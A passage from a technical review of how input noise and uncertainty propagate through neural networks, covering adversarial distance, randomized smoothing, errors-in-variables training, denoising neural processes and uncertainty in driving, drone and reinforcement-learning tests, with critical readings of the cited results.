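*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with 3,072 inputs, as in a CIFAR-10 photograph. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per input causes errors 1% of the time, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. The noise typically has a length of 5.54, because small changes to thousands of inputs add up. An adversary can therefore always cause an error with a change 24 times shorter than the typical random noise.

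Ford and colleagues compared this relation with real image classifiers. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and used a gradient-based attack to search for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the prediction for a flat boundary. A network trained to resist attacks deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. These results support the linearised flip probability as a rough guide for image classifiers, although the search may have missed nearer errors.

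*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves that, with $d$ inputs, a change in a random direction must be about $\sqrt d$ times as long as the shortest change that alters the predicted class. If an adversary controls a random $m$-dimensional subspace of the inputs, the factor is $\sqrt{d/m}$, so control over 1% of the dimensions reduces it to 10. The proof requires the boundary's curvature to be small, and the limit gets stricter as $d/m$ grows. The ball in 50 dimensions violates this condition, which is why random noise so easily moves a point out of it.

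Researchers can miss nearby boundaries by looking only in random directions. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) notes that in most random cross-sections of a network's input space, the boundary appears far from any typical example. A low flip probability therefore means that ordinary sensor noise is unlikely to change the class, but an attack may still change it.

### Randomized smoothing

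Randomized smoothing uses random noise to protect against chosen perturbations. Given any classifier $f$, it defines a smoothed classifier $g$, whose answer is the class that $f$ returns most often when Gaussian noise is added to the input. Let $p_A$ be the probability of that class and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that $g$ gives the same answer for every change to the input shorter than

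$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

With a noise of 0.5, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the certified radius is $0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64$.

For two classes, the least robust classifier that would give the observed $p_A$ has a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. A perturbation of length $\delta$ lowers this classifier's probability for class A to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \delta/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $\delta$ is less than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Because this is the worst case, the same bound holds for any network with that $p_A$, whatever its size or design.

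The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, not the original one. In the $|x|$ example with a noise of 2, the smoothed classifier predicts "outside" at 0.5, with a probability of 0.63 and a certified radius of 0.65. Its prediction is therefore guaranteed not to change between −0.15 and 1.15, although the original classifier predicts "inside" for most of that range. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) lists this as a key limitation for uses that must preserve the original predictions, such as physics simulations.

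Since nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a large network, Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. To certify a prediction, they use 100 noisy copies of the input to identify the likely top class and another 100,000 to compute a lower bound on its probability with 99.9% confidence. If the bound is not above one half, the method abstains. The number of copies used for the bound also limits the certified radius. Even if every copy gets the same class, the radius is at most 1.5 times the standard deviation of the noise with 100 copies, 2.5 times with 1,000 and 3.8 times with 100,000.

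Predicting a class without a radius needs fewer copies. The method abstains unless the most common class beats the second by more than chance could easily explain. With 100 copies, two classes and the same confidence, the most common class needs at least 67 votes. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the method abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. These abstentions come mostly from having too few samples. More samples would not help the robot at 2.0 m, because its 31% flip probability comes from the sensor.

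On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images as both correct and robust within a radius of 0.5, and 12% within a radius of 3. A radius of 1 allows one pixel to change from black to white, or 1,000 pixels to change by 8 levels out of 255. Certification took 110 seconds per image.

Smoothing also shifts boundaries as described above, but here the shift is a drawback, because the defender adds the noise to an input that may have been exact. Mohapatra and colleagues found that it harms some classes much more than others. On CIFAR-10, with networks trained on equally noisy images, raising the noise level from 0.12 to 1.0 reduced accuracy from 93% to 73% for the best class and from 68% to 21% for the worst. In a network trained without noise, more than three quarters of the classes had zero accuracy at a noise level of 0.5.

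*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) called smoothing the strongest certification method and slowness its main weakness. Both still largely hold in late 2026. Researchers have extended smoothing to new uses, including a language model that detects network intrusions. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), accuracy under the tested attacks was always higher than certified accuracy, by up to 30 percentage points, though the two were calculated on different sets of examples.

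*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces the certificate with a test that needs less computation but gives a weaker guarantee. The test is calibrated on sample data. For a radius of 0.14 on ImageNet, standard smoothing certified 70% of images with 2,000 forward passes each, while the test approved 56% with 51 passes, 50 of them for choosing the class. The test guarantees that, on average, an attack changes the prediction and still gets approved for at most 5% of future inputs, but this guarantee does not apply to any particular image.

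*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the sampling with linearisation. The method propagates the noise to the logits with the Jacobian, converts the result into a distribution over class probabilities, and draws samples from that distribution. The table gives the reported percentage of CIFAR-10 images that were both classified correctly and certified, at a noise of 0.5.

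| Method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, trained without noise | 8.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 9.8 |
| Sampling, trained with noise | 63.4 | 41.4 | 21.8 | 9.8 |
| Linearised, trained without noise | 85.4 | 81.1 | 75.2 | 0.7 |

The first and last rows should raise doubts about these certificates. Both concern networks trained without noise, and the smoothing theorem guarantees only the answers of the smoothed classifier. Direct sampling shows that this classifier is right about 8% of the time, so a method that reports 85% cannot be describing it accurately. The likely reason is that linearisation starts from the logits of the clean image and does not evaluate the network on noisy ones. The main theorem of Lin and colleagues bounds the error of converting Gaussian logits into class probabilities, but not the error of the linearisation before it.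 The decision boundary is still that of the original network, and the smoothing theorem gives no guarantee for it.

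## Training networks on noisy inputs of known precision

Propagation and input sampling both treat the trained network as fixed. But if it was trained on readings from an imprecise sensor, the network has learned how the outcome depends on those readings. That relationship is usually flatter than the one between the outcome and the true inputs.

### Why the fitted slope is too small

Suppose the true input $\zeta$ has mean 0 and variance 1, the outcome is exactly $2\zeta$, and the sensor's error has variance 0.25. The least-squares slope is the covariance of reading and outcome divided by the variance of the readings. The error is independent of the outcome, so the covariance is still 2, but the readings have a variance of 1.25. The fitted slope is therefore 1.6, which is 0.8 times the true one. In general,

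$$\frac{\text{fitted slope}}{\text{true slope}} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\zeta)}{\mathrm{Var}(\zeta)+\sigma_x^2}.$$

Statisticians call this attenuation, or regression dilution. A reading of 2.0 is more likely to be too high than too low, because more of the true values here lie below 2.0 than above it. If the true inputs are Gaussian, those with readings of 2.0 average 1.6, so the outcome averages 3.2 instead of 4.

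According to the formula, the bias does not depend on the number of training examples or on noise in the outcomes. A more flexible model does not reduce it either. In *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, Ting (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers on 1,000 noisy examples of $y=2\zeta$. Its predictions followed the formula for linear regression, with about 0.9 of the correct slope when the noise was a third of the spread of the true inputs and 0.5 when the two were equal. Changing the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made no difference. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar result for networks that use a noisy variable to correct for an outside influence. The remaining bias stayed the same as the training set grew from 400 to 25,600 examples.

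For new readings from the same sensor, the flattened slope of 1.6 predicts better than the true slope of 2, with a mean squared error of 0.80 instead of 1.00. But it causes errors when the sensor changes. If the new sensor gives an exact reading of 2.0, the network still predicts 3.2, when the correct value is 4.

The flattening also affects propagation. In this example, the correct variance of the outcome for a given reading is 0.80. Linearising the flattened network gives $1.6^2 \times 0.25 = 0.64$, which is too small. Using the true slope instead gives 1.00, which is too large because the calculation leaves out what we know about the distribution of true inputs.

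### Adding noise during training

Noise injection adds fresh random noise to the training inputs on every pass, usually to make a network more robust. In a linear model with slope $b$, noise of variance $s^2$ adds $b^2s^2$ to the average squared error, so it penalises steep slopes. If the inputs are already noisy, the injected noise flattens the fitted relationship further. In the example, injecting noise with the sensor's own variance raises the total input variance to 1.5 and lowers the fitted slope from 1.6 to 1.33. Ting argues that noise injection leaves the flattening unchanged, but by this calculation it makes the flattening worse.

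Noise injection helps in the opposite situation, when the training inputs are exact but later readings will be noisy. Adding noise as large as the sensor's to the training inputs then gives a slope of 1.6, the best linear slope for those readings.

### Treating the true inputs as hidden variables

Errors-in-variables models, which are much older than deep learning, distinguish each measured input from its true value during training. The 2026 paper *Tree-Based Predictive Models for Noisy Input Data* describes the Bayesian version, which treats the true inputs as unknown parameters and estimates them along with the rest of the model.

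Researchers first applied the idea to neural networks in the late 1990s. Van Gorp, Schoukens and Pintelon published an errors-in-variables training objective in 1998 and developed it further in 2000, but did not estimate the uncertainty of the predictions. In papers from 1998 and 1999, Wright trained Bayesian neural networks with uncertain inputs using the Laplace approximation, which represents the plausible parameters by a Gaussian centred on the best fit. According to Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich, he tested the method only on simple regression problems.

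McHutchon and Rasmussen published a related method for Gaussian processes in 2011. During training, it linearises the predicted curve and adds a term proportional to the squared slope to the output variance, so the expected errors are larger where the curve is steep.

Martin and Elster brought the approach to modern Bayesian deep learning. For each training example, their method draws $L$ candidate true inputs $\zeta_{m,1},\dots,\zeta_{m,L}$ from a Gaussian centred on the reading. It then calculates how probable the observed outcome would be under each candidate and averages these probabilities. For a batch of $M$ examples, training minimises

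$$-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\!\left(\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}p\big(y_m \mid \zeta_{m,l},\theta_m\big)\right) + \text{a penalty on large weights}.$$

Here $p$ is a Gaussian density with mean $f_{\theta_m}(\zeta_{m,l})$ and variance $\sigma_y^2$, and $\theta_m$ is a random dropout pattern.

This method averages the densities before taking the logarithm, whereas noise injection averages the losses of the noisy copies, so every copy has to fit the outcome. Suppose the outcome has a density of 1 under one candidate input and one in a million under another. The average of the two losses is 6.9, but the loss of the average density is only 0.7. An example therefore fits well if at least some plausible true inputs explain it. With one draw per example, the two methods would be identical. Martin and Elster used five draws, which roughly doubled the training time.

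The method also needs the size of the input noise. When Martin and Elster let training choose it freely, it often shrank to zero. They therefore fixed the ratio of input to output noise,

$$\sigma_x = \delta\,\sigma_y ,$$

and learned only $\sigma_y$. The constant $\delta$ is called the Deming factor, after the statistician W. Edwards Deming. In their simulations they set it slightly below the true ratio, because the learned $\sigma_y$ also absorbs some of the network's own errors. They began training without input noise and raised $\delta$ to its full value later.

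Prediction combines input sampling with dropout. Martin and Elster split the resulting variance by conditioning on the input, so the interaction term counts as model uncertainty.

### Better coverage, but not a steeper slope

Martin and Elster tested the method on two artificial tasks with a known true function. One used a "Mexican hat", a curve with a central peak and a dip on either side, with 300 training points. The other used a wavy function of five inputs, with 100,000 points. They measured coverage, the share of cases in which a nominal 95% interval contained the true function value. The table gives averages over 20 training runs, with prediction error measured against noisy outcomes.

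| Task | Input noise | Coverage, corrected | Coverage, ordinary | Error, corrected | Error, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican hat | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Mexican hat | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Mexican hat | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Five inputs | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Five inputs | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Five inputs | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

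Coverage improved in every row, while prediction error stayed about the same on the first task and rose by 6 or 7% on the second. Neither network reproduced the peak of the hat correctly.

The comparison does not show how much the special training contributed, because the ordinary network's intervals included only model uncertainty from dropout, not uncertainty from the sensor. Sampling the inputs of that network would have widened its intervals too, and might have achieved much of the gain without changing the training. Martin and Elster did not test this combination.

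Their version may also leave the slope uncorrected. In the experiments they assumed a flat prior, meaning that every true input is equally likely before the measurement, so the candidates are centred on the reading itself. For a linear model with slope $b$, the predicted outcome has mean $bx$ and variance $\sigma_y^2 + b^2\sigma_x^2$. Training can give this variance any value by adjusting $\sigma_y$, so with many draws and no weight penalty the best $b$ is the least-squares slope, which was 1.6 in the earlier example.

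A prior that matches the distribution of the true inputs would solve this problem. Martin and Elster's formulas allow a Gaussian prior, which in the example would centre the candidates on 0.8 times the reading. The network would then learn the true slope of 2 and still predict 3.2 at a reading of 2.0, because the candidates there average 1.6. The flat prior did little harm in the Mexican hat test, where the inputs were spread evenly between −1 and 1. Even the largest noise in that test would reduce the slope of a straight line by only 3%.

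The two real datasets, on wine quality and house prices, had no known true function to compare with. On the wine data, with equal input and output noise, the corrected network had almost the same errors as the ordinary one, but its uncertainty estimates were larger. Martin, Elster and Faller (2023) later presented a scalable version and reported significantly better predictions in image classification.

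### Estimating one hidden input per example

Ting's method, LatentNN, does recover the slope. It stores an estimated true input $\hat\zeta_i$ for every training example and adjusts all of these estimates together with the network's parameters. The loss is

$$\sum_i \frac{\big(y_i-f_\theta(\hat\zeta_i)\big)^2}{\sigma_y^2} + \sum_i\frac{(x_i-\hat\zeta_i)^2}{\sigma_x^2}.$$

The first term moves each input estimate towards a value that explains the outcome, and the second keeps it near the reading. For example, if the true slope is 2, the input variance is 0.25 and the output variance is 1, a reading of 1.5 and an outcome of 2.0 give an estimate of 1.25. This is halfway between the reading and 1.0, the input that would match the outcome exactly. With an output variance of 0.04, the outcome is much more informative and the estimate is 1.02.

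With one input and noise as large as the spread of the true values, LatentNN raised the slope of the predictions from about 0.5 of the correct value to about 1. With three related inputs at the same noise level, the slope rose from 0.2 to 0.7. Ting also tested LatentNN on simulated spectra of stars, from which astronomers estimate metallicity, the logarithm of a star's metal content relative to the Sun's. With only three informative pixels and 10% noise, an ordinary network had about 0.2 of the correct slope and LatentNN had 0.5. The ordinary network would predict −1.2 for a star whose true value is −2, overstating its metal content about sixfold. With 10 or 30 pixels, LatentNN reached at least 0.95 of the correct slope, since more pixels that respond to the same property make the noise easier to identify.

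These results partly reflect how Ting tuned the methods. He chose LatentNN's weight decay to maximise the slope on validation data, but chose the ordinary network's weight decay to minimise its prediction loss.

A correct slope also does not mean smaller errors. No outcome is available for a new reading, so LatentNN applies the learned function directly to the noisy value. When the noise is as large as the spread of the true inputs, the mean squared error is twice that of the flattened line. For an astronomer studying the rarest stars, avoiding a systematic shift towards the average may matter more than the larger error. The robot would do better with the flattened prediction as long as its sensor stays the same.

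LatentNN requires the noise levels of both the inputs and the outputs to be known in advance. If the assumed input noise is too small, it corrects too little, and if it is too large, it can correct too much. The extra parameters usually take up little memory. For 50,000 stars with 100 pixels each, there are 5 million of them, or about 20 megabytes.

### Denoising neural processes

A network can get both a correct function and good predictions by first estimating the true input behind a new reading. *DnNP* (2026) adds this step to neural processes, which are networks trained on many related tasks. Given a few known points from a new task, they can predict the rest with error bars. A typical task is to estimate air pollution across a town from a handful of sensors.

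The added part, called a denoiser, is a small network that uses the sensor's known noise covariance to turn each reading into a probability distribution over possible true inputs. The method draws an input from this distribution and passes it to the rest of the network. Training rewards accurate predictions and drawn inputs that are consistent with the readings, and it keeps the distribution close to a chosen prior.

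The paper's main theorem gives a minimum cost for ignoring input noise. Let $v$ be the correct variance of the outcome for a given reading, including the part from the input. If a model predicts a Gaussian whose variance is fixed at the output noise $\sigma_y^2$, its KL divergence from the correct distribution is at least

$$\frac12\left(\frac{v}{\sigma_y^2}-1-\log\frac{v}{\sigma_y^2}\right),$$

however good its mean prediction is. For the robot's contact time, $\sigma_y^2$ is 0.01 s² and $v$ is 0.05 s² in clear weather, so the minimum cost is 1.2. In fog, where $v$ is 0.37 s², it is 16. When the noise is small, halving its standard deviation reduces this minimum to about a sixteenth.

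The theorem covers only models that cannot widen their error bars. A network with a variance head can learn $v$ from the data if the sensor's precision is always the same, and the bound then falls to zero. The networks in the experiments appear to predict a standard deviation for each point, so the theorem may not explain their results. A second theorem proves that the denoising model can match the best possible prediction if the network can represent the true function and the exact distribution of true inputs, but not that training will find them.

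In tests on artificial curves, the denoising model had a lower negative log-likelihood than an ordinary neural process at all five noise levels. Its prediction error also changed little when the noise estimate was wrong. When the true noise was 0.3 and the assumed value ranged from half to twice that, the error stayed between 0.36 and 0.41.

The results for handwritten digits look more impressive but are harder to interpret. The task was to complete an image from 100 pixels whose recorded positions were slightly wrong. The accuracy score measured whether the digit was still recognisable.

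| Position noise | Ordinary | Denoising |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | – |
| 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

A noise of 0.001 moves a pixel by only 0.02 pixel widths on average, which should hardly affect the image. But the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.21, then stayed almost constant while the noise grew a hundredfold. Something other than the noise, perhaps a difference in training, probably caused most of that fall.

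In a real-world test with 34 air-quality sensors in Brookline, Massachusetts, denoising reduced the error in predicted particle pollution by 19 to 30%, depending on which inputs the model used. The reduction was 23% with location and temperature as inputs. But the thermometers were accurate to 0.2 °C. If temperatures varied with a standard deviation of 5 °C, noise of that size would reduce the slope of a linear relationship by less than 0.2%. The denoiser may instead help by adding random variation during training, which can reduce overfitting. Training the ordinary model with injected noise of the same size would test this.

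For air pressure at 29 Californian weather stations, the error fell by 25 to 49%, although the test period was only nine days. The negative log-likelihood improved for two of the three sets of inputs and was tied for the third. The method assumes that measurement errors are independent of one another, but *DnNP* acknowledges that sensors in both applications have spatially correlated biases, which it does not model.

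### Giving the network the noise level

A simpler approach is to give the network the sensor's standard deviation as another input. In the contact-time example, a variance head could then learn the correct variance for clear weather and for fog, instead of an average of the two.

Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich tested networks of this kind, following a 2023 study by Rodrigues, Abramo and Hirata in which the extra input improved performance on a toy classification problem. Their networks process the measured values and the standard deviations in separate first layers before combining them. The tests used Two Moons, the curve $x\sin x$ and Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. They compared an ordinary network against dropout, DropConnect, Flipout and ensembles of five networks. On Two Moons they also tried DUQ, which estimates uncertainty from the distance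 between an input's internal representation and the centre of the nearest class.

They trained the networks with one noise level and then increased the stated noise in testing, expecting the networks to become less confident. On Two Moons and Fashion-MNIST, only ensembles and Flipout clearly did, while Dropout and DropConnect hardly responded. On the regression curve, ensembles responded most consistently, but the paper gives conflicting descriptions of Flipout. When trained on five noise levels instead of one, most methods did not respond to the stated noise on Two Moons.

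Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich interpret this insensitivity as a failure to model input uncertainty, but their experimental design suggests otherwise. For the images, they supplied the clean picture as the measured value and filled the second input, meant for the standard deviation, with random numbers from a zero-mean Gaussian. About half of those numbers were negative, which a standard deviation cannot be. They appear to have prepared the Two Moons data in the same way.

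When the measured values are clean, the second input, the stated noise, contains no information about the correct class. A picture of a shoe is equally easy to recognise whatever noise is stated, so a well-trained network should ignore the second input. Training on more noise levels gives the network more evidence that this input is irrelevant, which would explain why most methods then stopped responding to it.

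The ensembles' response probably has a different cause as well. A stated noise far above the training level is an unfamiliar input, and ensemble members tend to disagree about unfamiliar inputs. That disagreement reflects model uncertainty, not how sensor error affects the output. A fairer test would add noise of varying size to the measured values and give the network the correct standard deviation each time.

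### Noise in measurements that are not inputs

Which quantity carries the noise also matters in *Disentangling Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), which models the oil temperature inside an electrical transformer at a floating solar plant in Spain. The network is trained to match measured temperatures at the edges of the oil and to obey the equation of heat flow in between. Noisier measurements raised the estimate of data uncertainty but hardly changed that of model uncertainty.

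The network's inputs, position and time, were exact. The added noise affected the temperature and load measurements, which serve as training targets and as terms in the heat equation. The experiment therefore shows that a variance head responds to noisier training data, as it should, but it does not test uncertainty from noisy readings used as inputs. The evidence consists of density plots for four days of operation. In the original data, estimated data uncertainty ranged from about 0.1 to 1.4, while estimated model uncertainty never exceeded about 0.016.

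A predicted uncertainty can increase with the noise and still be too large or too small. *DeepUQ* added noise to either the inputs or the outputs. For input noise, it calculated the correct output uncertainty by propagating the noise. The predicted data uncertainty increased with the noise in every experiment, but it was miscalibrated in half of the experiments that used ensembles.

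## Tests in driving, flight and repeated prediction

Most of the evidence so far comes from artificial data, standard image collections and random networks. Loquercio and colleagues tried propagation on images from a car's camera and in the control loop of a simulated drone. Their method combines moment matching with dropout and works on a network that somebody has already trained:

1. Replace each layer by its moment-matching version, which carries a mean and a variance for every unit but no covariances.
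2. Enter the reading and the variance of the sensor's noise.
3. Run the network $T$ times with dropout. Run $t$ gives an output mean $\mu_t$ and a propagated variance $v_t$.
4. Average the means to get the prediction $\bar\mu$, and calculate the total variance:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T v_t}_{\text{input}} + \underbrace{\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T(\mu_t-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{model}} .$$

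Suppose three runs predict contact after 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1 s, with propagated variances of 0.036, 0.040 and 0.044 s². The input contributes 0.040 s² to the total variance and the model contributes 0.007 s², so the total standard deviation is 0.22 s.

The formula has no term for output noise, such as noise from slipping wheels, and its missing covariances may make the propagated variance too small. Loquercio and colleagues choose the dropout rate after training, by trying 20 rates and keeping the one with the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL), so a higher rate can compensate for the missing variance. The total may then be about right even though the split between input and model uncertainty is wrong.

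### Steering, moving objects and a drone

One test network predicted a car's steering angles from a dataset of about 70,000 road images, another predicted how an object in a video would move next, and a third classified CIFAR-10 photographs. Each sampling method used 20 runs. Lower values are better in every column except accuracy.

| Method | Steering error | Steering NLL | Motion error | Motion NLL | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 NLL |
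|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout alone | 0.09 | −0.72 | 5.99 | 6.96 | 93.2% | 4.79 |
| Moment matching alone | 0.10 | −0.89 | 6.12 | 5.74 | 93.7% | 15.2 |
| Variance head with dropout | 0.11 | −1.1 | 6.79 | 5.28 | – | – |
| Moment matching with dropout | 0.09 | −1.0 | 5.91 | 4.07 | 94.0% | 2.65 |

The combined method was the only one that needed no special training. It came first on every measure except the steering NLL, where a network trained with a variance head did slightly better. That network could not learn the CIFAR-10 task.

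The steering score is weak evidence that the method can tell a reliable prediction from an unreliable one, because an error bar that ignores the image would score at least as well. If every prediction had the same error bar, equal to the typical error of 0.09, the score would be −1.9 by the formula that Loquercio and colleagues print, better than any method in the table. If their scores also include the usual constant term, the score would be −1.0, the same as the combined method.

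For object motion, Loquercio and colleagues report a 23% improvement in NLL. Percentages mean little here, because measuring the motion in different units would shift all the scores by the same amount and change the percentage. The difference of 1.21 means that the combined method typically gave the true motion 3.4 times the probability density, which is a large gain. The CIFAR-10 scores are hard to interpret, because a classifier that gave each of the ten classes a probability of 10% would normally score 2.30, better than all three methods. The CIFAR-10 scores may be on a different scale.

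The drone experiment tested whether the uncertainty helps in deciding when to use a network's predictions. A standard flight model leaves out effects such as air drag, so a small network predicted corrections to the drone's acceleration. The controller ignored a correction whenever its uncertainty was more than five times the average on held-out data. The table gives the tracking error on two paths flown at up to 7 m/s.

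| Controller | Circle | Figure-eight |
|---|---|---|
| Flight model alone | 0.271 | 0.299 |
| Linear correction | 0.086 | 0.298 |
| Network correction, always applied | 0.086 | 0.255 |
| Network correction, withheld when uncertain | 0.084 | 0.234 |

Withholding doubtful corrections reduced the error by 8% on the figure-eight and 2% on the circle. Most of the improvement over the flight model came from the network itself. Loquercio and colleagues describe both flights as unseen in training, but the training data included circles of the same radius and figure-eights at various speeds, so the test flights may have been new only in their speed. They did not try the same rule with dropout alone, so accounting for the sensor's noise may have contributed nothing to the gain.

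In a supplementary test of wrong sensor specifications, the combined method assumed a noise variance of 0.01 while the true variance rose from 0.01 to 0.05 and 0.1. Its log-likelihood, for which higher is better, fell from 0.95 to 0.30 and 0.11. At 0.05 it scored below both dropout alone (0.35) and moment matching alone (0.37), and it came first only at 0.1. Loquercio and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their method copes with rising noise better than the others. Noisier images also make every method's predictions worse, so the test does not isolate the harm from the wrong specification. Isolating it would require keeping the true noise fixed while changing the assumed value.

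With 20 runs, the steering network produced about ten estimates per second on a desktop graphics card, so a robot moving at half a metre per second would travel about 5 cm between estimates. More runs would have been slower and would have improved the NLL only slightly.

These tests did not compare propagation with input sampling, so they do not show which is better. Sampling would have been practical. A moment-matching run takes about as long as two ordinary runs, so 20 of them take about as long as 40 ordinary runs, each with its own noisy image and dropout pattern. If the outputs are Gaussian, 40 runs would estimate the total variance to within about 23%, with no approximation inside the network.

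### When each prediction becomes the next input

In forecasting and planning, a network often predicts the next state of a system, takes that prediction as its input, and repeats this hundreds of times. Uncertainty accumulates at a rate that depends on whether the errors at different steps are related.

Suppose a robot works out its position by adding up a network's predictions of how far it moves in each step, and each prediction has an error with a standard deviation of 1 cm. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the position has a standard deviation of 10 cm after 100 steps. An error from a wrong parameter is the same at every step, so the standard deviation grows to 1 m.

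Adams and Venturi (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models*, extend linearisation to this situation. Venturi's earlier work with Diamzon had treated only the input as random. The new method also treats the parameters as random, and it tracks the covariance $C_t$ that develops between the state and the parameters:

$$\Sigma_{t+1} = J_x\Sigma_tJ_x^\top + J_\theta\Sigma_\theta J_\theta^\top + J_xC_tJ_\theta^\top + J_\theta C_t^\top J_x^\top, \qquad C_{t+1} = J_xC_t + J_\theta\Sigma_\theta .$$

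Here $\Sigma_t$ is the covariance of the state after $t$ steps, $\Sigma_\theta$ is the covariance of the parameters, and $J_x$ and $J_\theta$ contain the network's derivatives with respect to the state and the parameters. The errors in the state and the parameters are independent at the start, so $C_0$ is zero, but they become dependent after one step because the parameters have affected the state.

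In the position example, both derivatives are 1 and the parameter variance is 1 cm². After $t$ steps, the covariance is $t$ cm² and the variance of the position is $t^2$ cm², which gives the correct standard deviation of 1 m after 100 steps. Without the covariance, the variance would be only $t$ cm² and the standard deviation 10 cm.

Sampling handles this dependence easily if each simulated path keeps the same parameters throughout. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) describes two ways to sample paths with an ensemble of five networks. Each path either stays with a single network or switches to a randomly chosen one at every step. Switching stops the errors of any one network from building up, and in the position example it would give roughly 10 cm instead of 1 m. Chua and colleagues chose sampling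 over Gaussian propagation because it makes no strong assumption about the shape of the distribution, and noted that little earlier work had compared the two.

Adams and Venturi tested their method on two chaotic systems, in which small errors grow quickly. One was the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified model of convection with three variables. An error in this system grows a hundredfold in 5.1 time units on average. They trained a network with about 9,000 parameters to advance the system by 0.01 time units, and used 3,000 sampled paths as the reference.

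The equations above failed well before then. The calculated variance was too large at first, then grew out of control after about 2 time units, or 200 steps. The true spread eventually levels off because a chaotic system like this one stays within a limited region, but a linear approximation puts no such limit on the calculated spread.

Adams and Venturi therefore combined the equations with sampling. They started from many random states, called particles, and calculated a separate Gaussian around each. Every 20 steps, they drew new particles from these Gaussians and reset the covariances to zero. With 1,000 particles, the results closely matched the sampled mean and spread over the full 5.1 time units, and the match was about as good with 100.

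But each reset also discards the covariance between state and parameters. In the position example, resetting every 20 steps treats the error as five independent errors of 20 cm each, which combine to 45 cm instead of 1 m. Losing the covariance seems to have mattered little for Lorenz-63, since intervals from 10 to 50 steps gave similar results. Resetting at every step can make the calculated variance much too small.

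The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes a chaotic pattern in space and time, was a harder test. Adams and Venturi represented the pattern by its values at 200 points and used a network with about 300,000 parameters. With only 100 particles, the method tracked the mean accurately and captured the early growth of the variance. The test covered 10 time units, about a quarter of the time in which errors grow a hundredfold. Storing the covariances between state and parameters took 48 GB of memory, and the calculation took about 13 hours. Without those covariances, the method avoided this memory use but substantially underestimated the variance.

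Sampling was probably much faster here. The reference used 3,000 paths of 500 steps, or 1.5 million runs of a small network. At roughly 600,000 operations per run, this is about $10^{12}$ operations, which should take an ordinary computer minutes. Adams and Venturi don't report a running time for the sampling. They describe their own program as a naive implementation, and the particles could run in parallel, but the program would need to become many times faster to match sampling.

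These experiments also do not show whether the forecasts had the right uncertainty, because the comparison with sampling tests only the calculation and not the assumptions about parameter uncertainty. Adams and Venturi estimated the parameter uncertainty from how much the parameters fluctuated late in training, then multiplied its standard deviation by 100 for one system and 5 for the other to make its effect visible.

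### Replacing samples in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Researchers in this field have compared calculation with sampling by how closely the two variances agree and by how well the program performs.

Many such programs train a network, the critic, to estimate the total future reward after a given action. The training target for each estimate is the immediate reward plus the critic's own estimate for the next state, so errors feed back into later targets. This is especially risky in offline reinforcement learning, where the program learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot test its estimates. It may never correct an error that makes an action look good.

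A common remedy is to lower the target when the next state is uncertain. Akgül, Haußmann and Kandemir (2024), in *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the penalty by moment matching. A learned model predicts the next state as a Gaussian, and they propagate this Gaussian through the critic to get a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The target is

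$$r + \gamma\mu - \beta\gamma\sigma ,$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $\gamma$ reduces the weight of future rewards, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The input uncertainty here comes from a prediction, not from a sensor. Their closest competitor, MOBILE, estimates the penalty from ten random next states.

The comparison covered 12 simulated walking and running tasks, with four training runs each. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert. The average score during training measures how quickly a method learns. Further tasks used recordings of random actions mixed with a varying share of recordings from a better policy.

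| Tasks | Measure | Moment matching | Sampling (MOBILE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Final score | 79.5 | 79.8 |
| Standard | Average during training | 70.5 | 67.7 |
| Mixed recordings | Final score | 45.1 | 45.4 |
| Mixed recordings | Average during training | 40.3 | 38.5 |

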